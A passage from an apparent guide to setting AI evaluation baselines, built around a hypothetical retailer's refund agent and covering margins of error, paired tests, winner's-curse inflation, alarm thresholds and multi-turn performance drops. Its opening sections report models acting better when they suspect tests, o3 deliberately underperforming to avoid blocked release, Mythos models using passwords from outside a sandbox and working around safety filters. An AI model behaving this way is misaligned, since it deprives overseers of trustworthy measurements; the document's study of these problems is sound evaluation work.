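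Suppose the refund agent gives in to a bullying customer 10% of the time when it takes the customer to be real, and 2% of the time when it suspects a test. If the March version recognises 20% of the test cases as tests, the retailer measures a rate of 8.4%. If the June version recognises 70%, the retailer measures 4.4%. The measured rate nearly halves, although both versions still give in to real bullying customers about 10% of the time, because they seldom suspect those customers of being testers.

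The most direct evidence that this happens comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model recognised many of the alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Even so, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the improvement.

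Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that, during a stage of training meant to improve o3's capabilities, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 reasoned about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of the scenarios, though, its misbehaviour stayed high or increased. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score will prevent its release. Between that stage of training and the finished model, the share of samples in which it deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in this scenario rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and its reasoning about graders and oversight also became more common. A tester who finds high awareness can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is worse than the measured one.

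Newer models have made the problem more pressing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. That same month, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it recognized a test, so counting a model's remarks underestimates how often it does.

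Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has a sandbox test score that is hard to interpret. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. It also voiced suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than other recent Claude models, apart from its sibling Fable 5.2. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement is probably genuine, because Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while voicing less suspicion, but we can't tell how much from the two Mythos percentages.

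Sometimes it is best to give up on a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown clear signs of recognising all three, so the company did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

A retailer that keeps its test should record the recognition rate next to the March score and measure that rate again in June. If the rate has risen sharply, the retailer should confirm any improvement on replayed conversations that the new version can't distinguish from real ones, or on a sample of actual use after release.

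### What a sample of real use misses

Random samples seldom contain very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its method, as tested, at about one case in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The next section covers how many cases a tester needs for rarer behaviours.

Old conversations also contain no requests that rely on abilities added later. If the June agent can change delivery addresses, the January trial won't show how it responds to a thief who wants someone else's parcel sent to a new address. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from fairly similar models, so they are no evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

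Privacy also limits which conversations can be used as test cases. People who let a developer reuse their chats may differ from those who don't, and the most sensitive conversations are probably the least likely to be in the sample. An outside auditor usually can't see any of these chats and has to trust the developer's figures or work with older public data.

Adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the system fail, fill some of these gaps. The retailer can write a hundred attempts to get a refund with forged instructions, even if nobody tried this in January. After release, dishonest customers will look for weak spots and tell each other about the ones they find, so an attack absent from the trial can become common within days.

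Tests that use attacks need a separate baseline because their score depends on how many attacks the testers include and how effective those attacks are. If attacks and ordinary requests shared one score, adding attacks would lower it even if the agent hadn't changed, just as a larger share of disputes in the usage mix does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the two kinds of evidence separately. An automated audit that tries to provoke misbehaviour found that the model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5. Monitoring of real use inside the company detected the model working around safety filters and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies.

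Testers can estimate the overall failure rate from selected cases if they know how they selected them. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If the retailer samples disputes at ten times the rate of other requests, it can count each dispute as a tenth of a case in its estimate. It can't make this correction for invented attacks, because nobody knows how often real customers will try them. It can still compare two versions of the agent on the same attacks. When its testers invent better attacks, it should run the old version on them too, so that it doesn't mistake a lower score on better attacks for a weaker agent.

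## Measuring and recording the baseline

The retailer has fixed the agent's configuration and drawn its 400 test cases. Before it can interpret June's 88%, it needs to know how much the score varies when the agent stays the same, so a single score isn't enough for a baseline. Running each case once would give 92%, but the same agent might score 91% on the same cases the next morning. Another 400 requests from the same customers would give a different score again.

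### Testing the agent against itself

Scores vary between runs of the same case. They also vary between samples because test cases differ in difficulty, so one sample may contain more hard disputes than another.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

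A system's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual cases vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent averaged 67.28 out of 100 over five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 test scenarios had a mix of passes and failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that this kind of variation makes failures harder to fix. When an agent always fails the same cases, engineers can look for what those cases have in common, but they have no such group to work on when the failures change from run to run, even if the accuracy is the same.

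The retailer should therefore run the March agent again and compare the two runs before comparing it with anything else. Suppose that on the second run, 9 cases go from right to wrong and 7 go from wrong to right. The score falls from 92% to 91.5%, and 16 cases, or 4%, have changed between right and wrong even though the agent is the same. A second score of 80% would more likely be due to a fault in the test, such as a database that still contains refunds from the first run.

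For a model answering single questions, the flip rate can be lower. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran a small Llama model on 25,282 questions. About 1.3% of the answers flipped, but the overall score moved by only 0.02 points. Hardware or software changes that in theory should have no effect flipped up to 2.8% of the answers.

Two or three runs are often too few to tell which of two agents is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. Comparisons based on three runs each would have favoured the weaker pairing 28–44% of the time.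 The study covers only one task, but a firm that tests an agent on its own work is in a similar position.

### The margin of error

Suppose that the agent handles a share *p* of all customers' requests correctly, and the retailer tests it once on each of *n* independent requests drawn at random. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the test score and *p*, is

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

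For an agent that scores 93.4% on 200 cases, the standard error is √(0.934 × 0.066 / 200), or 1.76 percentage points. About 95% of such tests give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is about 3.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The recorded score of 92% on 400 cases has a margin of 2.7 points. The score on disputed refunds, 70% on 60 cases, is much less certain, with a margin of 11.6 points. Disputes cause about 90% of the retailer's losses, so it would be sensible to add more disputes to the test, then weight the scores by the usage mix as before.

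Running the same cases again is a poor substitute for new ones. If each of *n* cases runs *k* times, the variance of the average score (the standard error squared) is

*B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *k*)

*B* is the variance between cases, and *W* is the variance between runs of the same case. Running each case more times shrinks only the second term. For the agent at 93.4%, with 4% of cases changing result between runs, running 200 cases five times each would lower the margin from 3.4 points to about 3.0. Using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different cases would lower it to 1.5.

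Someone who treats 200 cases run five times each as 1,000 independent results would mistakenly report the smaller margin. A cluster bootstrap is one way to avoid this. It repeatedly draws cases at random, keeps all the runs of each case together, and measures how much the average varies. The job-search company Indeed (2026) recommends this method, with three or five runs per case if the budget allows. The same care applies to 20 test cases that an engineer wrote by changing the names in one original, since the agent will tend to pass or fail them together.

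### How many cases to use

A test has to be large enough to detect the smallest fall that matters. With separate random samples for the two versions, the number of cases needed per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true scores before and after the fall. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting apparent rises as well as falls, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which is called 80% power. To detect a fall from 93.4% to 90.4%, the retailer needs about 1,290 cases per version. With 400 per version, the smallest fall it could detect with the same power is nearly six points.

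By this standard, the drop from 92% to 88% is inconclusive. If the retailer had used a different 400 cases in June, an unchanged agent would show a difference at least that large about 6% of the time.

Pairing means giving both versions of the agent the same cases and comparing the results case by case. It can show whether the agent has changed using far fewer cases than an unpaired comparison. Kübler and colleagues use a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar described in 1947, which ignores every case on which the two versions agree. If the agent hasn't changed, each remaining case is equally likely to have flipped in either direction.

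Suppose that between March and June, 24 cases go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The score still falls by four points, but 32 coin tosses would split 24 to 8 or more unevenly only about 0.7% of the time. Chance is now a poor explanation. In general, with *b* cases getting worse and *c* getting better out of *n*, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

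In this example it is 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for separate samples.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed, especially when the flip rate is low. To detect a three-point fall in which 4% of cases get worse and 1% get better, the retailer needs about 430 cases instead of 1,290. If the two versions' results were unrelated, about 15% of cases would flip and pairing would save nothing. The retailer won't know the flip rate between versions in advance, but it can use the rate from the self-test as a starting point.

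Since only flips count, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which it was always right or always wrong. Removing such questions cut the benchmark almost in half but kept more than 85% of the flips caused by two methods of compressing the model. The retailer could use a shortened set as a quick check after each edit, but it would need the full set for the baseline. The shortened set no longer resembles real use, and it could miss failures that a broken tool causes on requests the agent had always handled correctly.

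### The cases in the test and the cases they stand for

A score can describe how the agent does on the retailer's 400 cases or how it would do on all requests like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026).

The two kinds of accuracy can have the same value but different margins. Benchmark accuracy covers a fixed set of cases, so its margin depends only on the variation between runs. With a 4% flip rate, the retailer's 92% has a margin of about 1.4 points as a description of those 400 cases, but the full 2.7 points as a forecast for customers. A report that gives a margin without naming the kind of accuracy is therefore ambiguous.

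Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider pool of questions. It estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the spread of the pool together, so the results on each question inform the estimates for the others.

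The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, says the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower margins of error. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer comparing such a pair could say that one model did better on those questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

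The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. They answered each table question more consistently from run to run, but their results varied more from one table question to another. The difficulty estimates also help check the test itself. On GPQA-Diamond, they correlated only weakly with the difficulty the question writers had assigned.

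The narrower margins depend on having enough data and on extra assumptions about it, some of which testers can check. With one agent and one run per case, the retailer can't tell a hard case from an unlucky run, so it should begin with simple averages and repeated runs.

### Behaviours too rare to count

The formula for the standard error breaks down when a test finds no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. The earlier equation for the highest failure rate *p* compatible with *n* clean cases, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, has a convenient shortcut. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

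*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A test of 400 cases with no failures is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.75%. The same rule gives the number of cases needed to find a rare failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, the retailer needs 30,000 cases. For a failure rate of one in 200,000, the limit that OpenAI gave for its replays, the retailer needs 600,000.

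Detecting a change in a rare behaviour is harder still. By the sample-size formula, showing that a rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 cases per version. Small counts are easy to misread. If the March test finds no unauthorised payments and the June test of the same size finds two, the rate may not have risen, since two random events would both fall in the June test a quarter of the time even if the rate were unchanged. The retailer should still investigate both payments, because unauthorised payments are unacceptable under its specification, however rare they are.

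### Why the best run makes a bad baseline

Suppose the retailer's engineers write five versions of the agent's instructions, test each on a separate set of 200 cases and release the one that scores highest. Suppose also that all five are equally good, with a true score of 93.4%. Their test scores will differ by chance, and the highest of the five will be on average 1.16 standard errors, or about two points, above the true score. The retailer therefore records a baseline of about 95.4%. When it tests the agent again in June, the expected score is 93.4%, so the agent will seem to have lost two points even though it hasn't changed.

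Comparing more versions inflates the winner's score further. With 16 equally good versions, it would be about three points too high. Testing all the versions on the same cases helps somewhat, because an easy set of cases raises every score and doesn't affect which version wins. Larger tests also help, since four times as many cases halve the inflation.

Luck can also inflate the top score on a public leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders in a 173-entry snapshot of SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To test their method of correcting for this on 14 benchmarks, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error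 in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

Reusing a small test many times can inflate a score. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. After many rounds on the same 16 cases, the final scores were 13–20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen cases. With 256 cases, the gap was 1–5 points.

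The highest score may also come from a run that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared their six pairings in 312 runs. Ten runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and the seven highest scores all came from these ten.

It is still sensible to release the best of several candidates. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best rule-abiding program from three attempts produced a better program. But the score used to choose the winner shouldn't become the baseline. The retailer should test the winner again on cases that weren't used to choose it and record that score, even if it is lower. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh cases were enough to remove the average bias from a measured improvement, although single estimates were still off by about six points.

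### Setting the alarm in advance

A deviation threshold has to be wide enough to ignore ordinary variation and narrow enough to catch losses that matter. The self-test measures the ordinary variation. With 16 flips in 400 cases, the difference in score between two runs of an unchanged agent has a standard error of √16 / 400, or one percentage point.

An alarm set at three points would then go off by chance about once in 700 tests. If the retailer drew 400 new cases each time, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the same alarm would go off by chance about once in 17 tests. Either way, the alarm would miss a real three-point fall about half the time, because the measured fall is as likely to be smaller than the true one as larger.

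The second part is the cost of each mistake. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm and *m* the chance of missing a real fall. If a real fall has probability *q*, the expected cost of a threshold is

(1 − *q*) × *f* × cost of a false alarm + *q* × *m* × cost of a missed fall

Suppose the retailer tests every three months and handles 25,000 requests in that time. Using the figures given earlier, an average error costs about $76, so a three-point fall that goes unnoticed until the next test costs about $57,000. Investigating a false alarm costs $3,000, and the managers guess that a real three-point fall happens in one quarter out of ten.

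| Alarm at a fall of | False alarms | Missed three-point falls | Expected cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16% | 2% | $560 |
| 1.25 points | 11% | 4% | $510 |
| 2 points | 2% | 16% | $970 |
| 3 points | 0.1% | 50% | $2,850 |

The cheapest threshold is about 1.25 points, or a net loss of five cases. It allows more false alarms than the customary 5% because a missed fall costs 19 times as much as an investigation. The inputs are guesses, but the exact threshold matters little, since any value from 1 to 1.5 points costs within about $50 of the minimum. The first response to an alarm can be as cheap as running the test again.

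A threshold that suits one test can fail on another. Kübler and colleagues tried a rule from earlier research that treated any loss of up to two points as negligible. Under that rule, a real loss of 0.79 points on their 25,282 questions counted as negligible, although the paired test detected it easily.

Each score needs its own threshold, and each added threshold is another chance of a false alarm. If the retailer tracks ten independent scores with a 5% false-alarm rate each, about 40% of tests will produce at least one false alarm. It could require a larger change before a minor score raises an alarm, and keep the more sensitive thresholds for disputed refunds. If a failure is never acceptable, a single case is enough to raise an alarm.

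### What to write down

By June, the engineer who ran the March test may have left, so the record has to be enough for a stranger to repeat it:

| Item | The refund agent's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide on release in March, then detect any decline |
| Configuration | Every model with its exact version and provider, plus instructions, tools, memory, filters and settings |
| Test cases | All 400 requests, how the retailer drew them, the usage mix, the frozen order records and the date shown to the agent |
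| Grader | Its version, its rules and its reasons for each mark |
| Runs | The number of runs, their dates, and how the retailer counted crashes and timeouts |
| Results | Right or wrong for every case on every run, and a score with its margin for each task |
| Ordinary variation | 16 of 400 cases flipped in the self-test |
| Selection | Five sets of instructions tried, and the fresh cases that gave the final score |
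| Alarm | A fall of 1.25 points or any unauthorised payment, and who responds |
| Known gaps | No photographs of damaged goods |

The results for each case are easy to lose because a summary needs only the total. Without them, the retailer can't make a paired comparison in June and, in the earlier example, would need about three times as many cases to detect the same fall. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends keeping full logs of what the system and the grader did, together with the exact version of the test code. Each log should state whether it comes from debugging, tuning or the final test, so that nobody mistakes a trial run for the baseline.

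Published results rarely meet even a much lower standard. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool that collects AI test results and shows what is missing from each. For an ordinary test, they looked for only two settings needed to rerun it, the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, they also looked for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items. A retailer that uses a published score as its baseline will usually be unable to reproduce it.

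The tool also flags scores for the same model and measure that differ by more than 5% between sources. Where several organisations had reported a result, 52% of the comparisons exceeded that limit. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the flag doesn't account for the size of the test. If a model's true score is 50%, its scores on two separate 100-question tests will differ by more than five points over 40% of the time.

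## How the baseline changes the size of a measured drop

A system's score can fall between two test conditions even though the system hasn't changed, and the size of the drop depends on which condition the tester starts from. Suppose the retailer wants its agent to take phone calls too. It tests the agent on 400 spoken refund requests under simulated Christmas-rush conditions, with shop noise behind the caller and a slow order database, and the agent handles 80% correctly. To measure the effect of the rush, the retailer can compare this result with either of two earlier scores on the same requests. The agent scored 95% when engineers read the requests aloud in a quiet room, and 83% over ordinary phone lines in the conditions of a normal week. The drop is 15 percentage points from the first baseline and 3 from the second.

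If *s*₀ is the baseline score and *s*₁ the score under harder conditions, both as fractions, there are three common ways to express the drop:

point loss = *s*₀ − *s*₁

relative loss = (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / *s*₀

growth in errors = (1 − *s*₁) / (1 − *s*₀)

| Measure | Against 95% (quiet room) | Against 83% (normal week) | What the retailer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point loss | 15 points | 3 points | How many more callers in every 100 get the wrong outcome |
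| Relative loss | 15.8% | 3.6% | How large a share of its correct outcomes the agent loses |
| Growth in errors | 4 times as many | 1.18 times as many | How much more work there is for the people who repair mistakes |

Both columns are correct. Of the 15 points lost, 12 are lost on any ordinary call, and the rush adds only 3. A manager deciding whether to hire extra staff for December needs the 3-point figure, because the other 12 points are lost all year. An engineer deciding whether to work on phone lines needs the 12-point figure. It would be wrong to attribute all 15 points to the rush.

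Growth in errors is the easiest of the three to misread, because it becomes very large when the baseline is nearly perfect. Falls from 99% to 96% and from 95% to 80% both quadruple the errors, but the first affects 3 more callers in 100 and the second affects 15 more.

### A smaller drop in a worse system

Suppose a rival supplier offers system B, and the retailer's own agent is system A:

| | System A | System B |
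|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 95% | 80% |
| Christmas rush | 80% | 72% |
| Point loss | 15 points | 8 points |
| Relative loss | 15.8% | 10% |
| Growth in errors | 4 times | 1.4 times |

A is the better choice for a retailer in December because it handles more calls correctly in the rush, where it does as well as B does in a quiet room. B's supplier could still truthfully advertise B as the more robust system, because its drop is smaller on all three measures.

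The drop matters more if conditions may get worse than those in the test. If conditions worsened by the same amount again and each system lost as many points as it did the first time, A would score 65% and B 64%, and A's advantage would almost be gone. Losses may not continue at the same rate, so a retailer worried about worse conditions should test them directly.

The choice of measure can also change which system appears to have declined more. Suppose one agent falls from 95% to 85% and another from 50% to 40%. Both lose 10 points. The relative loss is about 11% for the first and 20% for the second, but errors triple for the first and grow by only a fifth for the second. Researchers who publish just one of these measures may not notice that their choice affects which agent looks worse. Publishing each agent's scores before and after the drop lets readers calculate all three measures.

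Some drops are small because the test is too easy or too hard to show a larger one. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that nearly every score is close to the maximum. If the retailer's phone test contained only questions about order status, the agent might score 99% in the quiet room and 98% in the rush, which would reveal little about how noise affects disputes. A floor effect occurs when a system's baseline score is so low that it can't fall much further. An agent that gets 10% of disputes right in the quiet room can't drop 15 points in the rush.

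Guessing can score above zero. If the agent only has to choose between granting and refusing a refund, and each is correct half the time, guessing scores 50%. An agent that falls from 60% to 52% has lost 13% of its score, but it has lost 8 of the 10 points by which it beat guessing.

### Two verdicts on image classifiers

In an early example from image recognition, two measures led to different conclusions about progress. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier is a program that names the object in each one. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made damaged copies of ImageNet's validation photographs and called the result ImageNet-C. They used 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They tested classifiers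 trained only on clean photographs.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To put the 15 kinds on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let *E* be a classifier's error rate on one kind of corruption, averaged over the five severities, and *E*₀ its error rate on clean photographs. Let *A* and *A*₀ be the same rates for AlexNet. The two measures are

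corruption error = *E* / *A*

relative corruption error = (*E* − *E*₀) / (*A* − *A*₀)

The first measure compares final levels, and the second compares drops. Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged each over the 15 kinds of damage and expressed it as a percentage, with AlexNet scoring 100 on both and lower scores being better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7 on the first measure and 105.0 on the second. Classifiers had therefore become much better at handling damaged photographs by the first measure but slightly worse by the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement came from greater general accuracy and that robustness itself had barely changed.

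The error rates behind these scores, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption, give a fuller picture:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean photographs | 43.5% | 23.9% | ResNet-50 |
| Errors on damaged photographs | 78.9% | about 61% | ResNet-50 |
| Point loss | 35 | 37 | AlexNet |
| Relative loss of correct answers | 63% | 49% | ResNet-50 |
| Growth in errors | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | AlexNet |

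AlexNet classified 56.5% of the clean photographs correctly, so its accuracy could fall by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's could fall by 76.1. The conclusion that robustness hadn't improved therefore depends on measuring the drop in points rather than as a share of clean accuracy. ResNet-50 kept about half of its clean accuracy on damaged photographs, while AlexNet kept little more than a third.

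Dividing by a reference system's drop is also a problem when that drop is small. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error rate by only 17 points. SqueezeNet, a smaller network, has a relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression, but between 98 and 129 on each of the other 14 kinds of corruption. A corruption that affected AlexNet relatively little therefore has a large effect on SqueezeNet's average.

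Some later designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50 scored 68.2 for corruption error and 88.6 for relative corruption error. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, 25.6% against 23.9%, but scored better on both corruption measures, with 73.4 and 92.8. Someone who used clean photographs to choose between the two for a dirty outdoor camera would have picked ResNet-50, which handled corrupted images worse.

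### Agents under faults and rewording

Rabanser and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. They run all the tasks under ordinary conditions, run them again with something changed, and compute

robustness = accuracy with the change / accuracy in ordinary runs

with a maximum of 1. They made three kinds of change:

- faults, such as failed tool calls and login errors, which they injected with a probability of 20%
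- changes to the tools' interfaces, such as different names and data formats
- five rewordings of each task, written by GPT-4o, with the same meaning as the original

Apart from the maximum, this ratio is one minus the relative loss. In the earlier example, system A would score 0.84 and system B 0.90. This follows from the researchers' aim of measuring reliability separately from capability, so that a weak but steady agent can score well. They acknowledge that this way of separating the two is subjective.

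Because the score is capped at 1, an agent that does better after the change gets the same score as one that stays the same. Results also vary by chance, so an agent that the change doesn't affect will average slightly below 1, since chance can lower its score but can't raise it above the cap.

Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for faults and for changed interfaces. Rabanser and colleagues call this a ceiling effect and note that they tried only some of the changes that agents meet in practice, so the result doesn't show that agents can cope with any broken tool. Scores differed much more between models when requests were reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Many models recovered from real technical failures but did worse on reworded requests.

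The retailer could repeat the rewording test and find almost no drop, simply because of its baseline. A benchmark usually has one wording for each task, and the ordinary runs use it. The retailer's 400 cases come from customers who write in many styles, so any trouble the agent has with unusual wording has already lowered its baseline score. A ratio close to 1 would then mean that the new rewordings are no harder than the customers' own. This is one reason to report accuracy alongside the ratio, as Princeton University's comment to NIST recommends.

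### Giving instructions in one message or several

People often leave out details in their first message to a chatbot. A customer writes "I'd like to return something", then mentions that it is a coat, and later says when it arrived. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this lowers models' performance. It used tasks that already had a complete instruction, which served as the baseline.

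The researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six kinds of task: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. A language model split each instruction into short pieces, and the researchers checked and edited the results. One problem is to find how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

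Fifteen models then worked on the instructions under three conditions. In the "full" condition, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the "sharded" condition, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In the "concat" condition, the model received all the pieces as a list in one message. With ten runs of each instruction, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

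Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, with an average relative loss of 39% across tasks and models. The paper's introduction gives the drop as 25 points, from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of only 28%. The results table fits the 39% better, since the average score across models falls from about 67 to 40 out of 100, a loss of 27 points. A reader who takes the 39% for percentage points would overestimate the drop by almost half.

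Splitting an instruction also rewrites it, and a careless rewrite could lose information, but the concat condition shows that the new wording isn't the main cause of the drop. When the models received all the rewritten pieces at once, they kept on average 95.1% of the score they got with the original instructions. Scores in the sharded condition were still about 36% lower than the concat baseline.

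The control is more important for weak models. OLMo-2-13B, a small open model, loses about half of its full score when the instruction comes in pieces. But the rewording alone lowers its score by 13.5%, and the loss is closer to 42% when measured against its concat score. Without the control, the researchers would have attributed the whole drop to the conversation.

Two more conditions help narrow down the cause. Laban and colleagues ran them with two models on four of the tasks:

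| What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message (full) | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message (concat) | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message (sharded) | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with every earlier piece repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message to the model contains everything it needs, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than when it receives the same pieces in a fresh conversation, so forgetting what the user said can't fully explain the drop. In the study, models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and then rely too much on their own earlier answers.

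Much of the average loss came from models becoming less consistent. A model's score in its better runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B are a real example of systems A and B. When the instruction is given in pieces, Gemini's average score over the six tasks falls from 78 to 47 and Llama's from 43 to 25. Gemini loses 31 points and Llama only 19, but their average relative losses are almost the same, at about 36% and 38%. Laban and colleagues point out that smaller models have less room to fall. Gemini still scores higher with the instruction in pieces than Llama does with the full instruction.

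How realistic the 39% drop is depends on who is using the model. The simulated user eventually supplies every detail and never changes the request, so the researchers expect models to do worse in real conversations. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that a model given an instruction in pieces is scored on the best of several attempts, while a model given the full instruction gets only one. But real users often give more than one detail at a time. Laban and colleagues tested two models on 31 instructions split into fewer pieces and found that even splitting an instruction in two caused problems.

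For a product whose users rarely write a complete instruction, the full condition is an idealised baseline. Those users would never see a drop of 39%, because they would get the lower level of performance from their first day. The 39% is useful to a developer who wants to know how much performance could improve if models were better at conversation.

### Later work on the multi-turn drop

Newer models still show the drop. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average loss was 33%, down from 39% in the original study. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article gives concat as the one-message condition, while the original 39% was measured against the full condition. If the 33% was measured against concat, the comparable 2025 figure is about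 36%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop exists but dispute the explanation. They argue that the models' underlying ability is intact and that the drop comes from a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. They report that a method based on this idea reduces the loss significantly for a range of models. The concat scores fit their view, since the models can do the tasks when they have all the pieces at once. The customer gets the wrong refund under either explanation, but the cause affects what engineers should try to fix.

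*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can close most of the gap, with a model's own answers to complete instructions as the only examples of correct answers. The study treats the concat score as the ceiling and measures what percentage of it each model reaches when the instruction comes in pieces. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached more than 100% of its ceiling after training because its concat score had fallen. The percentage can rise either because the model does better on instructions in pieces or because its concat score drops, so both scores are needed to tell which happened. The test has only about 100 instructions per task, which limits how precisely it can measure the recovery.

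### The Epic sepsis model

In the experiments described so far, the same researchers measured both scores. A buyer more often has a developer's figure measured in one place and its own figure measured in another. US hospitals faced this problem with a tool for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The tool gives each patient a risk score and updates it every 15 minutes.

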